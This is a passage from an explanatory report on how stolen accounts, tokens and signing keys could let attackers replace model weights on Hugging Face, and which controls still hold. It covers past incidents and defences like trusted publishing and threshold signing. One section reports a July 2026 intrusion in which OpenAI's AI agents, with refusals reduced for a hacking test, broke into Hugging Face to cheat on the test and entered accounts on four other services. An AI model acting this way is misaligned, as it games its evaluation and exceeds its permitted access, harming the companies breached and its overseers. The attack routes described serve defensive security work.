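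| Priya's signing key and write token | Changes to repositories that Priya cannot change | It stays above the thief's files | Nothing |

### Tokens

A read token lets the thief download every private repository that Priya can read, including AIOrg's unreleased models. The thief cannot use it to harm people who download Translator_v1, because it gives no permission to change files. But once the thief has copied the weights, AIOrg cannot make them secret again.

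A private repository may also contain a more powerful credential, such as a write token that a colleague left in a script. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes a scanner that searches all repositories and commits for passwords, tokens and keys. The scanner tests each one and emails the owner if it works. The test can miss a working credential if the service that issued it is down at the time.

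With Priya's write token, the thief can replace the weights of any model she can change. *Create a User Access Token*, a guide from the business software integration company StackOne, lists commits, branches, tags and repository settings under the equivalent permission on a fine-grained token. If AIOrg uses resource groups, the thief can reach only the models in Priya's groups, which protects AIOrg's other models but not the users of Translator_v1.

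A thief with an administrator's token may be able to do more than change files. Hugging Face documents a command that lets administrators use their own token to revoke a colleague's, and its instructions for resource groups mention that a program can change a member's role. Hugging Face doesn't say on either page which type of token these actions need. Until it does, an organisation should treat the theft of an administrator's broad token almost as seriously as the theft of the administrator's session.

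### Sessions

When Priya logs in, the website gives her browser a secret that it accepts in place of her password until the session ends. A thief who copies that secret, or who finds her computer unlocked, doesn't have to pass the two-factor check. They can upload files through the browser with her role and open her personal settings, where users create access tokens and register keys.

A token or key that the thief adds there may keep working after the session ends. In its token instructions, Hugging Face tells users to delete or refresh a leaked token, but does not say that changing a password cancels existing tokens. If Priya changes her password but overlooks a token she did not create, the thief may still be able to push.

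If AIOrg requires administrators to approve tokens, Hugging Face holds the new token as pending and emails up to five administrators, who could then notice it. The thief could still replace the weights through the browser, which doesn't require a token.

Token approval does not stop a thief who has an administrator's session, because Hugging Face approves administrators' own tokens automatically and sends no notification. The thief could also switch off the approval policy, give another account the admin role, or move models between resource groups. Since administrators manage the other members, the thief could probably demote or remove the people who would otherwise respond. An organisation with two administrators might then need help from Hugging Face's staff to regain control.

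### Signing keys

A signing key gives no right to push, so a thief who has only Priya's key cannot change Translator_v1. They can still make commits whose signatures match her public key and publish them from their own account, in a copy of the repository or in a pull request.

Such a commit might get the Verified label, depending on how the hub looks up keys. Hugging Face says it checks a signature against the key in the author's profile. If "author" means the person named in the commit rather than the account that pushed it, the thief's pull request would contain a Verified commit in Priya's name. Her colleague Tom might accept it because of the label. He would be more likely to notice the fraud if he checked which account had opened the pull request.

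A thief with both the key and a write token does not need Tom. Their commit has the right permissions, appears under AIOrg's badge and passes every signature check, including one by a downloader who got Priya's public key from AIOrg's website. Only evidence from outside the repository could expose it. For example, Priya might notice a commit she did not make, or a user might wonder why AIOrg had not announced the new weights.

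### Why all three controls can fail together

Someone who visits Translator_v1 after such a theft sees a verified organisation and a Verified commit, and can assume that the hub checked the uploader's permissions. All three checks depend on the accounts of AIOrg's members, so they are not separate confirmations. Hugging Face grants a member's permissions to whoever presents that member's credentials, keeps the organisation's badge in place whichever member publishes, and verifies commit signatures against keys that members register in their settings.

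The numbers here are invented for illustration. If each control had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the probability of all three failing together would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If one stolen session defeats all three, and such a theft has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year, that probability is at least one in 100. Assuming independence would then understate the risk by a factor of at least 10,000.

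The dependence is least obvious for signatures, because Priya's private key may be on a computer the thief has never touched. But the thief could make a new key with Priya's email address on it, which would satisfy Hugging Face's matching rule because Priya has already verified that address. Once the thief had registered the key, the hub would mark commits signed with it as Verified.

Hugging Face's instructions for adding a key are to paste it into a box on the settings page and click a button, and they mention no further check. The company may also ask for the password again or send an email, without saying so in the instructions. If it does neither, the documented rules imply that anyone with access to the account's settings can obtain the Verified label.

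Hugging Face cannot determine who registered a signing key or which computer holds it. Jiang and colleagues therefore overstated what commit signing does there when they described it as validating that a commit came from a specific individual on a specific machine.

### Can a token alone add a key?

Stealing a token that can register keys would be nearly as serious as stealing a session, and some hosts allow tokens to do this. GitLab's *User SSH and GPG keys API* documents a request that lets any authenticated user add a GPG key to their own account. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Git SSH keys* explains that a program can add an SSH key, which Git accepts in place of a password, if its token has the necessary permission.

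Hugging Face documents no equivalent. Its descriptions of read and write tokens cover only repository access. StackOne's guide lists permissions for repositories, discussions, collections, billing and organisation settings, but none for keys. That list is incomplete because StackOne included only what its product needs. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduced a "Full Access" preset without specifying everything it contains.

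A Hugging Face token probably cannot add a key, though no source confirms this. If so, a thief with a write token could not register a key of their own. But if the hub itself signs web uploads, this restriction would do little to protect people who read only the labels.

### When a signature still exposes a thief

Commit signing helps most when Priya keeps her private key away from the credentials she uses to push, for example on a small hardware device. A thief who copies a token from her build server then cannot sign commits as her.

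Downloaders also have to know which key to expect, because Hugging Face shows the same "Verified" label for any key on the account. Suppose AIOrg published the fingerprint of Priya's key, a short string that identifies it, on its own website before the theft. Downloaders who compare that fingerprint with the key behind a new signature will notice if the thief has registered a different one. A key can also change for innocent reasons, such as a new laptop, so AIOrg would need to announce each replacement somewhere that a thief with Priya's account could not edit.

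Even then, somebody has to reject commits without the expected signature, or at least notice them. Hugging Face has no documented setting for rejecting them. AIOrg could run a program that checks each new commit and warns the other maintainers, but anyone who downloaded the model between the commit and the warning would already have the thief's files.

If AIOrg does all of this, a thief with Priya's session can still change Translator_v1 but cannot make the change look like her signed work. A valid signature may not protect anyone if AIOrg leaves out any part.

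### How many models one account can change

Jiang and colleagues made the only broad measurement of this danger in 2022. They used commit histories to count the repositories linked to each maintainer, and their results suggested that the theft of one account could affect hundreds of models. They called this count the maintainer's reach, a term from earlier research on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Reach varies so much among the thousands of maintainers in their graph that it needs a logarithmic scale, on which each step is ten times the last.

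Commit histories omit people who have never used their write access, but can also overstate a maintainer's reach. They may include a contributor who never had write access but whose pull request a maintainer accepted, or someone who has since left the organisation. Author names are typed in, so a name can even belong to someone who has never used the hub.

Some of the accounts with the greatest reach may have been automated ones that update many repositories at once. They would still be a risk, because a program has to store its token somewhere and an attacker could steal it.

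It is also unclear how Hugging Face compares with other registries. Jiang and colleagues wrote that their graph resembled the results for npm, where a small share of maintainers could affect a much larger share of packages. But they suggested that access might be more evenly spread on model hubs, because models cost more to develop than ordinary packages, and they called for further studies.

### Detecting a theft

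Priya may be the first person able to recognise a theft, since she knows which changes she made. Hugging Face could email her whenever somebody creates a token or registers a key on her account, but its documentation does not mention such an alert. GitHub notifies the owners of an organisation when somebody adds a deploy key to one of its repositories, though *Configure email notifications for new deploy keys* (2021) announced that owners could unsubscribe.

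Organisations on Hugging Face's Team and Enterprise plans also have an audit log. Each entry gives the person, the action, the time, a location and an anonymised internet address. Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* lists every type of event that the log displays, including:

- changes to members' roles and to the rules for joining;
- the end of a token approval policy;
- the deletion or renaming of an organisation;
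- the deletion of a repository or of a large file in one.

The list has no event for an ordinary push, or for an SSH or GPG key that a member adds to their own account. The log is therefore more useful for detecting a stolen administrator's session than a stolen write token. It would record an intruder promoting a new administrator, but not replacing the weights of AIOrg's most popular model. That change appears only in the repository's history, where the thief can choose the name on the commit and may later be able to squash the history.

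GitHub gives investigators more evidence than Hugging Face does. GitHub announced in *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) that its audit log could include a hash of the token or key behind an action. The hash identifies the credential without revealing it. After a leak, an organisation's owner can search the log for the token and trace what somebody did with it. On Hugging Face, AIOrg would have to work out from commit histories which changes came from the thief, and the times in those histories may be false.

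A maintainer can also learn of a leak from a stranger. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed secrets, reports 114 occurrences of Hugging Face tokens per million commits in *Hugging Face user access token*. The figure probably includes tokens that no longer worked, because the company raises alerts for invalid ones too. Its software can test a token and revoke it through Hugging Face's public service, which then emails the owner.

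That email may be the owner's first sign of trouble, but it doesn't show whether anybody used the token in the meantime. It is also little help if the thief controls the owner's mailbox.

### Recovery

AIOrg has to remove the thief's access before it repairs the model, or the thief can undo the repair. Deleting the stolen token stops it working everywhere at once. If the thief had a session, Priya also needs to look for tokens, SSH keys and signing keys that she did not create. If the thief had an administrator's session, the other administrators need to check every member's role, the joining rules and the token policy.

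They should also replace the organisation's own API token, which is shared and easy to forget. According to Hugging Face, members with the read role can view this token, but only administrators can refresh it. Hugging Face can also cancel tokens itself in an emergency, as it did after an intrusion into its app-hosting service described in ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

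Git makes restoring the files fairly easy if the history is intact. In the forum thread *How to revert to an earlier commit on a repo?*, a respondent suggested cloning the repository without its large files, resetting it to an earlier commit and force pushing the result. Since the commit contains only pointers to the weights, the maintainer doesn't have to download or upload gigabytes of data. The respondent advised duplicating the repository first.

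Using a force push to undo a harmful commit after a theft also removes that commit from the branch's history, so users can't look there to find out whether they downloaded the bad version. AIOrg could instead add a new commit that restores the old files, which keeps the harmful commit visible.

Restoration is harder if the thief squashed the branch. A respondent in *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* explained that Hugging Face did not design squashing as a way to delete uploaded data, so the old weights may still be in storage. Deleting a large file is a separate action, which the audit log does record. AIOrg should not depend on the old weights still being in storage, though. A copy on its own computers would let it restore the model whatever the thief had deleted, and comparing hashes would show which published version was the last good one.

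Repairing the repository on the hub does not change copies that people have already downloaded. Their programs may keep using the thief's weights from a local folder for months. Some users may have fine-tuned the weights or converted them to another format and published the result under a new name. Revision pinning protects people who chose a good commit before the theft, but anyone who pinned the harmful one will keep requesting it. AIOrg's best option is to publish the hash of the bad weights and the dates when they were available, so that users can check their own copies.

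### If the maintainer is dishonest

If Priya herself published weights with a hidden fault, Hugging Face would accept her credentials, show AIOrg's badge and mark her signature Verified, just as it would for a thief using her key and token, but this time the evidence about her identity would be true. Tom could expose a thief by phoning Priya to ask whether she had made the change. The call wouldn't expose a dishonest Priya, because she would say yes and give him a plausible reason.

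Identity controls may still discourage Priya. Jiang and colleagues noted that verifying an organisation lets users hold it liable for malicious models, and a signature makes it harder for Priya to deny her part. These controls don't discourage a thief in the same way, because the blame falls on somebody else. Priya could also try to escape blame by claiming that her account was stolen. If AIOrg has no record of which credential pushed the commit, or from where, it may be unable to disprove her claim, and an honest maintainer whose account really was stolen would have trouble proving it.

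A stolen account and a dishonest maintainer also need different responses. After a theft, AIOrg can give Priya new credentials and keep trusting the work she did before the theft. If she was dishonest, new credentials would only restore her access, and her colleagues could not choose a date before which her work was clearly safe. They would have to remove her and re-examine every model she had changed, including those with valid signatures.

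## What have real compromises shown?

Since 2023, researchers have twice found ways to tamper with other people's models on Hugging Face, and intruders have twice reached the company's own systems. The public reports on these four cases describe no change to the weights of a published model. Attackers on software package registries have gone further and released harmful versions under trusted names.

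### Access tokens in public code

Programmers sometimes paste an access token into their code and forget to remove it before publishing. In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that 1,681 of them still worked. The researchers submitted each token to a Hugging Face service that returns the token's permissions and its owner's name and organisations.

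The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, VMware and Hugging Face itself. Much of this access was probably read-only. The researchers found 655 users whose tokens had write permission, but only 77 of them could write to an organisation's repositories. The organisations they could write to included Meta (Llama 2), EleutherAI (Pythia) and BigScience (Bloom), all of which had models with millions of downloads.

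The researchers could also have changed 14 datasets that each had tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Anyone who trained a model on an altered dataset could have produced a faulty model, even if nobody had changed the model's own repository. The tokens also gave access to more than 10,000 private models.

To prove their access, Lasso's team created a model repository called "test" in Meta's organisation. They did not alter an existing model, so the claim that they could have replaced Llama 2 rests on the permissions that Hugging Face listed for the token. Lasso sells security products and had an interest in a dramatic result, but a repository under Meta's name is strong evidence that the token worked. Lanyado does not say whether anyone else had found the tokens first, but others could have, because the team used the two sites' ordinary search functions.

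Hugging Face's permission check worked as designed, accepting valid tokens with sufficient rights. The failures came earlier, when users published their tokens and nobody noticed. Lanyado criticised Hugging Face for not searching for exposed tokens and revoking them, which GitHub already did with its own tokens.

The researchers also found that Hugging Face had not fully withdrawn an old type of token that belonged to an organisation rather than a person. The company had declared these tokens obsolete, and its Python library refused to log in with them. The tokens could no longer change anything, but the hub's servers still accepted them for reading. Because the library runs on the user's computer, the researchers were able to remove this check from their copy and download a private Microsoft model.

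After Lasso's warning, Hugging Face stopped the old tokens from reading repositories, and many of the affected organisations cancelled their exposed tokens the same day. Hugging Face has since added fine-grained tokens, a scanner for leaked secrets and a public service for cancelling any token someone finds. These measures shorten the time a leaked token works and can limit what it gives access to, but users still publish tokens.

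### A bot that maintainers trusted

Some older model files can contain code that runs as soon as somebody opens them. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores only the weights. To encourage its use, the company ran a conversion service. Any user could enter the name of a public repository, and an official account called SFconvertbot would open a pull request there with the converted file.

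HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (21 February 2024) showed that an attacker could take over the conversion service. The service opened models from strangers in the same environment that held its bot's access token, so a malicious model could have read the token and sent it to an attacker.

With that token, an attacker could have opened pull requests in the bot's name on any repository. A maintainer who checked which account had opened a request would have found the genuine SFconvertbot. The attacker could also have altered the service to tamper with every model it converted. If a user had asked it to convert a private model, the attacker could have stolen that user's token as well.

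Maintainers still had to accept the bot's changes, but they seem to have trusted it. On one of Google's image-recognition models, the only pull request that Google had ever accepted came from the bot, and it made a change that the maintainers could not read. Google had rejected another pull request that edited the model's description. People had downloaded the model 3,836,972 times in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anybody had tampered with it.

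The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Microsoft and Google had both accepted some of them. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from each company and found that those with an accepted change from the bot had 16,342,855 downloads in a month. These figures show how far a harmful conversion could have spread, but they do not count actual harmful conversions. The researchers stopped before taking the token or altering anyone's model. They asked whether somebody else had compromised the service earlier, but had no evidence either way.

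The main failure was that untrusted files and a powerful credential shared one environment. The service compared the size of each new file with the original and stopped if they differed by more than 1 per cent. This check could catch an incomplete conversion, but it could miss replaced weights, because different weights for the same model design can take up exactly the same space.

Maintainers could have run a much stronger check, because a conversion should leave every value unchanged. A program can load both files in an isolated environment and compare the values one by one. That check would not work for a retrained model, whose values are supposed to change.

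HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could close the service or protect it. The study does not report which the company did. The study advised maintainers to examine any repository that had accepted a conversion, because fixing the service would not undo changes they had already merged.

### Secrets stored with applications

Three months later, Hugging Face found an intruder in Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. Applications often need passwords or tokens, and Spaces can store these secrets separately to keep them out of the public code. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, the company said it suspected that somebody had accessed some of them without authorisation. The OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024) lists the incident under 31 May 2024.

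The rights of each stolen token determined what the intruder could have changed, and a password for another company's service could have let the intruder cause damage outside Hugging Face. ITPro reported that the number of affected users was unconfirmed. The notice does not mention any altered models. It also does not explain how the intruder got in, so outsiders cannot tell which control failed.

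The affected users may have done nothing careless, since they had kept their tokens in the place Hugging Face provided for them. The people whose tokens Lasso found had published them by mistake. A maintainer can therefore lose a token through a break-in at the hub and not know until the hub sends an email.

Hugging Face cancelled some of the tokens and notified their owners. To protect the secrets in Spaces, it began using a key management service, which stores and controls encryption keys. It also expanded its search for leaked tokens and made fine-grained tokens the default. The company said it had completely removed organisation tokens, which made actions easier to trace. But its current description of members' roles still mentions an organisation API token, so administrators should check whether they have one.

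Hugging Face also planned to withdraw its broad read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the broad ones could. More than two years later, its documentation still lists the read and write tokens.

### The intrusion of July 2026

In the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026, attackers got much further into the company's systems. They reached several internal clusters (groups of servers that work together) and took credentials for those clusters and for the company's cloud services. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of the company's later investigation, which also mentions the internal network and the system that holds Hugging Face's own source code. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July.

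The attackers were OpenAI's models working as AI agents, planning and carrying out a series of actions themselves. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software faults, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test (OpenAI, 2026). The agents concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

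Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The table compares its main conclusions with the first notice. The comparison uses Schneier's quotation and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology company noze.

| Subject | First notice, 16 July | Later report, 27 July |
|---|---|---|
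| Customers' content | Still under investigation | The agents accessed five datasets, apparently connected to the test solutions |
| Customers' records | Still under investigation | The agents read records about search queries |
| Public models | No evidence of tampering | No models affected |
| Hugging Face's own software | Verified clean | The agents had write access to source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes |

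The last row shows why a report needs to separate what intruders could change from what they did change. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean nobody had the access to make one. If the agents had put harmful code into Hugging Face's software, they might have affected users who never downloaded a model from the hub.

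Hugging Face had good evidence about its published packages because it could compare their hashes with the expected ones, and noze reports that they matched. The evidence about models is harder to judge because the company's first notice said it had found no evidence of tampering but didn't explain how it had looked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* restated this more strongly, saying that nobody had tampered with public models. Hugging Face's own later wording was almost as firm.

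The conclusion is plausible, partly because the agents had little reason to alter a model. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, and the five datasets fit that explanation. The lack of damage is therefore better evidence of what the attackers wanted than of how well the hub protects its models. An intruder with the same access who wanted to poison a popular model might have behaved differently.

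Outside checks have not settled whether the models on Hugging Face were intact, either. OpenAI used the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its understanding of what the agents did in both companies' networks. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the two organisations examined events from 7 to 13 July and concentrated on how the agents worked together, which is a different task from checking the models. After the July report, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as missing.

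Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

OpenAI also found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials, of the kind Lasso had searched for in 2023, to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Searching for leaked passwords and trying them takes a person time, but an AI agent can do it as a minor step in a larger task.

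### Why an intruder in the hub is a different problem

Priya's permissions still limit a thief who has her token, but an intruder who controls the servers may be able to bypass the permission check, because those servers perform it. Resource groups and roles would not limit such an intruder, since the same servers enforce them.

Priya can also do much less about a break-in at the hub, because deleting her token protects her only if the intruder had copied it. In July 2026, Hugging Face sensibly advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. But if an intruder had changed a file directly in storage, her account activity might not have shown it.

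The hub also provides most of the evidence. It stores the commit history, labels commits as Verified and keeps the audit log. A thief with Priya's token cannot rewrite that log, but an intruder in the hub's servers might be able to, so after a serious break-in the company running it has to work out which of its records it can still trust. Hugging Face drew partly on logs it recovered from a server outside its network that the agents had used, which gave it a second record to compare with its own.

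These are general dangers of a hub intrusion. Hugging Face has not reported that the agents in the July 2026 intrusion could rewrite its model storage, its audit log or its Verified labels. Access to some of a company's clusters does not imply access to all of its data, because large companies usually keep important systems separate.

### When attackers published harmful software

Attackers have used trusted publishers' access on package registries. In September 2025, attackers posing as npm support staff emailed Josh Junon, who maintained several very popular npm packages, and asked him to update his two-factor login. He entered his details on a fake website, and the attackers used them to take over his account.

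The attackers could then release new versions of everything Junon maintained, and published harmful versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code ran in web browsers and was written to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attackers. Security researchers noticed within hours, and Junon and npm's staff removed the harmful versions.

Two-factor login failed here because a person can type a temporary code into a fake website, and the attacker can use it on the real one before it expires. In response, GitHub, which owns npm, planned to replace such codes with login methods that work only on the genuine site and to make publishing tokens expire much sooner.

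The compromise of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image-recognition models, exposed a weakness in automated publishing. In December 2024, an attacker interfered with the service that built the package, and the project's normal process then released two versions containing a program that mined cryptocurrency. The project published with short-lived credentials, similar to those Hugging Face introduced in 2026, and produced signed statements of where each file came from. These statements were accurate even for the malicious files, which had come from the project's own build service.

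The maintainers removed the harmful versions, but two more appeared within days. The attacker had published these with an old token that the project left in place when it adopted short-lived credentials. The new files had no signed statements, which helped investigators see that the attacker had used a different route. PyPI accepted the files anyway because it did not require the statements. A team that moves to Hugging Face's short-lived tokens would have the same weakness until it deleted its old tokens.

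XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and gradually earned the trust of its maintainer, Lasse Collin, who eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. This allowed Jia Tan to release two versions with a hidden back door in February and March 2024 without stealing anything. On some systems, the back door would have let whoever held a particular private key run commands on other people's servers.

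Jia Tan had permission to publish and signed both releases with a genuine key, so checking the signatures would only have confirmed that the files came from a maintainer. The missing control was a comparison between the release and the public source code, because the script that activated the back door was in the downloadable release but not in the Git repository.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door by accident in March 2024. While investigating why logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should, he traced the delay to XZ Utils. Linux distributors returned to older versions of the software, and Collin took back control of the project and released a clean version. Most users of stable Linux releases had not yet received the harmful code.

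All three attacks were discovered because somebody could examine the software and identify the harmful instructions. Freund needed luck to notice the delay, but he could then trace it to its cause. An engineer could not trace a model's strange answers to their cause in the same way.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

None of the four Hugging Face cases involved an attacker using a stolen account to replace the weights of a verified organisation's existing model. Lasso's team could have done this but chose not to. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter was in an impostor's repository, and the harmful part was a script.

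Even if there were no such reports, that would be weak evidence that nobody has done it. A replaced weight file looks like an ordinary update in the history, and the model may still pass its usual tests. Users who notice worse results may blame their own settings or a poor round of training. A company that discovers the change can restore the old file without telling anyone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves altered ten models in a year and each alteration independently had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a public report. The probability of seeing no reports would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If nobody had altered any models, it would be 100 per cent, ignoring false reports. A year without reports would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely with no attacks as with ten. If each alteration had an 80 per cent chance of a report, as might be true of harmful code in a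 popular package, the probability of seeing no reports after ten attacks would be about one in ten million.

A better reason to think that attacks using poisoned weights are rare is that a malicious script is easier to make and gets results sooner. Poisoned weights would suit a patient attacker with a particular target. The XZ Utils back door shows that such attackers exist, since Jia Tan worked on the project for more than two years before releasing it.

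## Which controls still hold when one account is stolen?

A thief who copies Priya's logged-in session can replace the weights of Translator_v1 under AIOrg's badge, probably with a Verified label. A control can stop this only if it requires something the session does not contain, such as a colleague's approval or a second person's signing key. Controls that only make the session harder to steal are cheaper and easier to find, but they don't help once it has been stolen.

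### Logins that resist phishing

Josh Junon lost his npm account because he typed a valid login code into a fake website. With a passkey or hardware security key, the user has no code to type. The user's device creates a separate pair of keys for each website. At login, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the site the browser is visiting. A signature made on a fake site contains the fake address, so the real site rejects it.

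GitHub has accepted physical security keys through WebAuthn, the web standard for this kind of login, since 2019 (GitHub, 2019). It also lets users choose between passkeys that sync across their devices and passkeys that stay on one device (*Introducing passwordless authentication on GitHub.com*, GitHub, 2023). A synced passkey survives the loss of a phone, but somebody who takes over the cloud account that stores it may be able to copy it. To use an unsynced passkey, a thief needs the device itself, but the user needs a spare in case that device is lost.

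Hugging Face was late to support passkeys. In September 2025, its *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* described only codes from a phone app, and that December juhoinkinen (2025) was still asking a member of staff to comment on a request for passkeys in *Passkey authentication*. The hub now accepts them, but the Hugging Face page on organisation security offers no way to require a passkey specifically, so AIOrg cannot stop a member from relying on codes.

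Account recovery can also bypass a strong login. Under the September 2025 instructions, a user who had lost both the password and the second factor could prove their identity to support staff with an SSH key or an access token. Someone who stole Priya's token from a build server would therefore have one of the accepted proofs. Staff may make other checks, but a token that can only upload one model should not help anyone recover a whole account.

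The larger gap is that a passkey protects only the login, so it doesn't stop an attacker who copies a session that is already logged in. Hugging Face asked for the second factor at each login and every 30 days, so a copied session might work for weeks. In 2024, attackers took over the GitHub account of a contributor to Top.gg, a directory of programs for the chat service Discord, apparently by stealing browser cookies. They then added a malicious commit through GitHub's website. A hub could limit what an attacker can do with a stolen session by asking for the passkey again before an upload or a change to the account's keys, though this would interrupt maintainers more often.

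In July 2026 Hugging Face made narrow tokens easier to create by adding ready-made sets of permissions, including one for build services. But narrow, short-lived tokens have a similar limit to passkeys, because someone with Priya's session can upload without a token or create a new one.

### Publishing from a build system

Trusted publishing is the method that lets a build service upload to Hugging Face without a permanent token. PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* (2023) had already brought it to Python packages, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had done the same for JavaScript packages. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes a process that would work as follows for Translator_v1:

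1. Priya opens the model's settings and names the GitHub repository, the branch and the workflow file (the instructions for the build job) that may publish it.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow it belongs to.
3. The job sends this statement to Hugging Face with the name of the model it wants to change.
4. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with Priya's settings. If every value matches exactly, it returns a token that can write to Translator_v1 and nothing else for 60 minutes.

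Neither side stores a secret. *Trusted publishing* (2023), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that even the settings in the first step are public. A thief who copies them gains nothing, because GitHub will not sign a statement that a job from the thief's repository belongs to AIOrg's.

Harmful code inside the build job can use the job's token while the job runs, and a leaked token could work for up to about an hour, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The claim in GitHub's announcement that the temporary credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" is therefore too strong as a general description of the method.

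The method also makes the source repository as sensitive as the model. If Priya names only the repository in her settings, anyone who can run a job on any of its branches can publish new weights. Hugging Face recommends naming the branch and workflow as well. PyPI lets maintainers restrict publishing to one GitHub "environment", where GitHub can hold a job until a named person approves it. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, npm configurations created since 3 September 2026 allow staged publishing by default, and maintainers choose whether a job may also publish directly.

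A thief with Priya's session can use her write role to add a trusted publisher of their own, without attacking the build system. If they name a GitHub repository they control, they can probably keep publishing after Priya ends her sessions and deletes every token. AIOrg would have to check each model's list of trusted publishers during recovery. The Hugging Face audit log records when somebody adds or removes one.

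Trusted publishing gives AIOrg a useful warning sign. Hugging Face attributes pushes made this way to a system user marked "[OIDC]" and records which external job made them. If every genuine release of Translator_v1 comes from the build system, new weights pushed from Priya's account are a reason to phone her and check.

### Approval by a second person

If a second person has to approve a contributor's changes, a thief who steals the contributor's account must also steal the approver's account or deceive the approver. GitHub can enforce this rule on a branch, but Hugging Face documents no equivalent.

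A rule that requires a second person's approval can fail when one account is stolen, depending on its details. Suppose Tom opens a pull request and a thief has Priya's account. The thief adds a harmful commit to Tom's branch and then approves the request as Priya. Two people appear to have taken part, but the thief used only one account. To prevent this, GitHub has an optional setting that requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest push.

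AIOrg could protect its model on Hugging Face by combining GitHub's rule with trusted publishing. It would publish only from the main branch of its GitHub repository and require a second person's approval for every change to that branch. Each pull request for a release would include the SHA-256 hash of the new weights, and the build job would upload a file only if its hash matched. AIOrg would then reduce its Hugging Face members to the read role so that they could not bypass the build system.

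Hugging Face does not explain whether a trusted publisher keeps working after the person who added it loses the write role. It probably does, since the pushes belong to a system user, but AIOrg should test this first. The arrangement would require a build service that can handle AIOrg's weights, and it would delay each release. A person who maintains a model alone could not use it.

Administrators remain the weak point on both sites. An administrator on Hugging Face could still upload weights alone. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes how one privileged user on GitHub can switch off a rule, make the forbidden change and switch the rule on again. In 2018, an attacker took over the GitHub organisation of Gentoo, a version of Linux, apparently with an administrator's password. The attacker removed every developer's access and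 pushed malicious changes. A review rule that one administrator can cancel would not have stopped the attack.

### Threshold signing

Threshold signing requires signatures from at least *k* of *n* listed keys. If AIOrg lists keys for Priya, Tom and a third maintainer, Lena, and requires two signatures, a thief with Priya's key still needs Tom's or Lena's. A thief with login sessions for two maintainers' accounts could satisfy GitHub's approval rule, but would still need two keys to meet the signing threshold. Each maintainer can keep their key on a separate hardware device.

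The Update Framework (TUF) is a software update design that uses signing thresholds. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* after finding that existing update systems had little or no defence against a stolen key. TUF assigns different keys to different tasks. One set signs the hashes of the files, another signs the list of current versions, and a root set signs the list of keys trusted for each task. The root keys can stay offline because their owners rarely need them. If a thief takes a signer's key, the root holders sign a new list of trusted keys without it, and users' software stops accepting signatures made with the stolen key.

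TUF can also stop a rollback to an old version that has a genuine signature. The signed list of versions has a number and an expiry date, so a program can refuse a list that has expired or is older than the last one it received.

Thousands of strangers publish on an open hub, and most of them will not look after an offline key. *Diplomat* (Kuppusamy, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2016) adapted TUF to such sites through delegation, in which one set of keys authorises another to sign for particular projects. As evidence of the need for this, the paper lists major repositories that attackers had compromised at least once, including those of GitHub, npm, Debian and WordPress. By 2016, Docker had deployed the system and the Python and Ruby communities were integrating it.

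Whether TUF stops an account thief depends on who holds the delegated keys. In Python's proposals for PyPI, the minimum version keeps the signing keys on PyPI's servers, so users can install a new upload at once, but an attacker who takes those keys can sign anything. A thief with a maintainer's password would not need the keys, because PyPI would sign the thief's upload like any other. The maximum version adds keys held by developers, so a stolen password is no longer enough. However, developers must register and protect those keys, which few publishers on PyPI or Hugging Face did when signatures were optional.

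### How gittuf applies thresholds to a repository

gittuf extends these ideas to Git. Maintainers store their rules and a signed log inside the repository, and each maintainer's own computer checks them. If AIOrg required two of its three maintainers to approve any change to the main branch, a release would go through these steps:

1. Priya prepares a commit with the new weights.
2. Tom signs an approval that names the branch, the commit it points to now and the hash of the folder after the change, which also fixes the exact weights.
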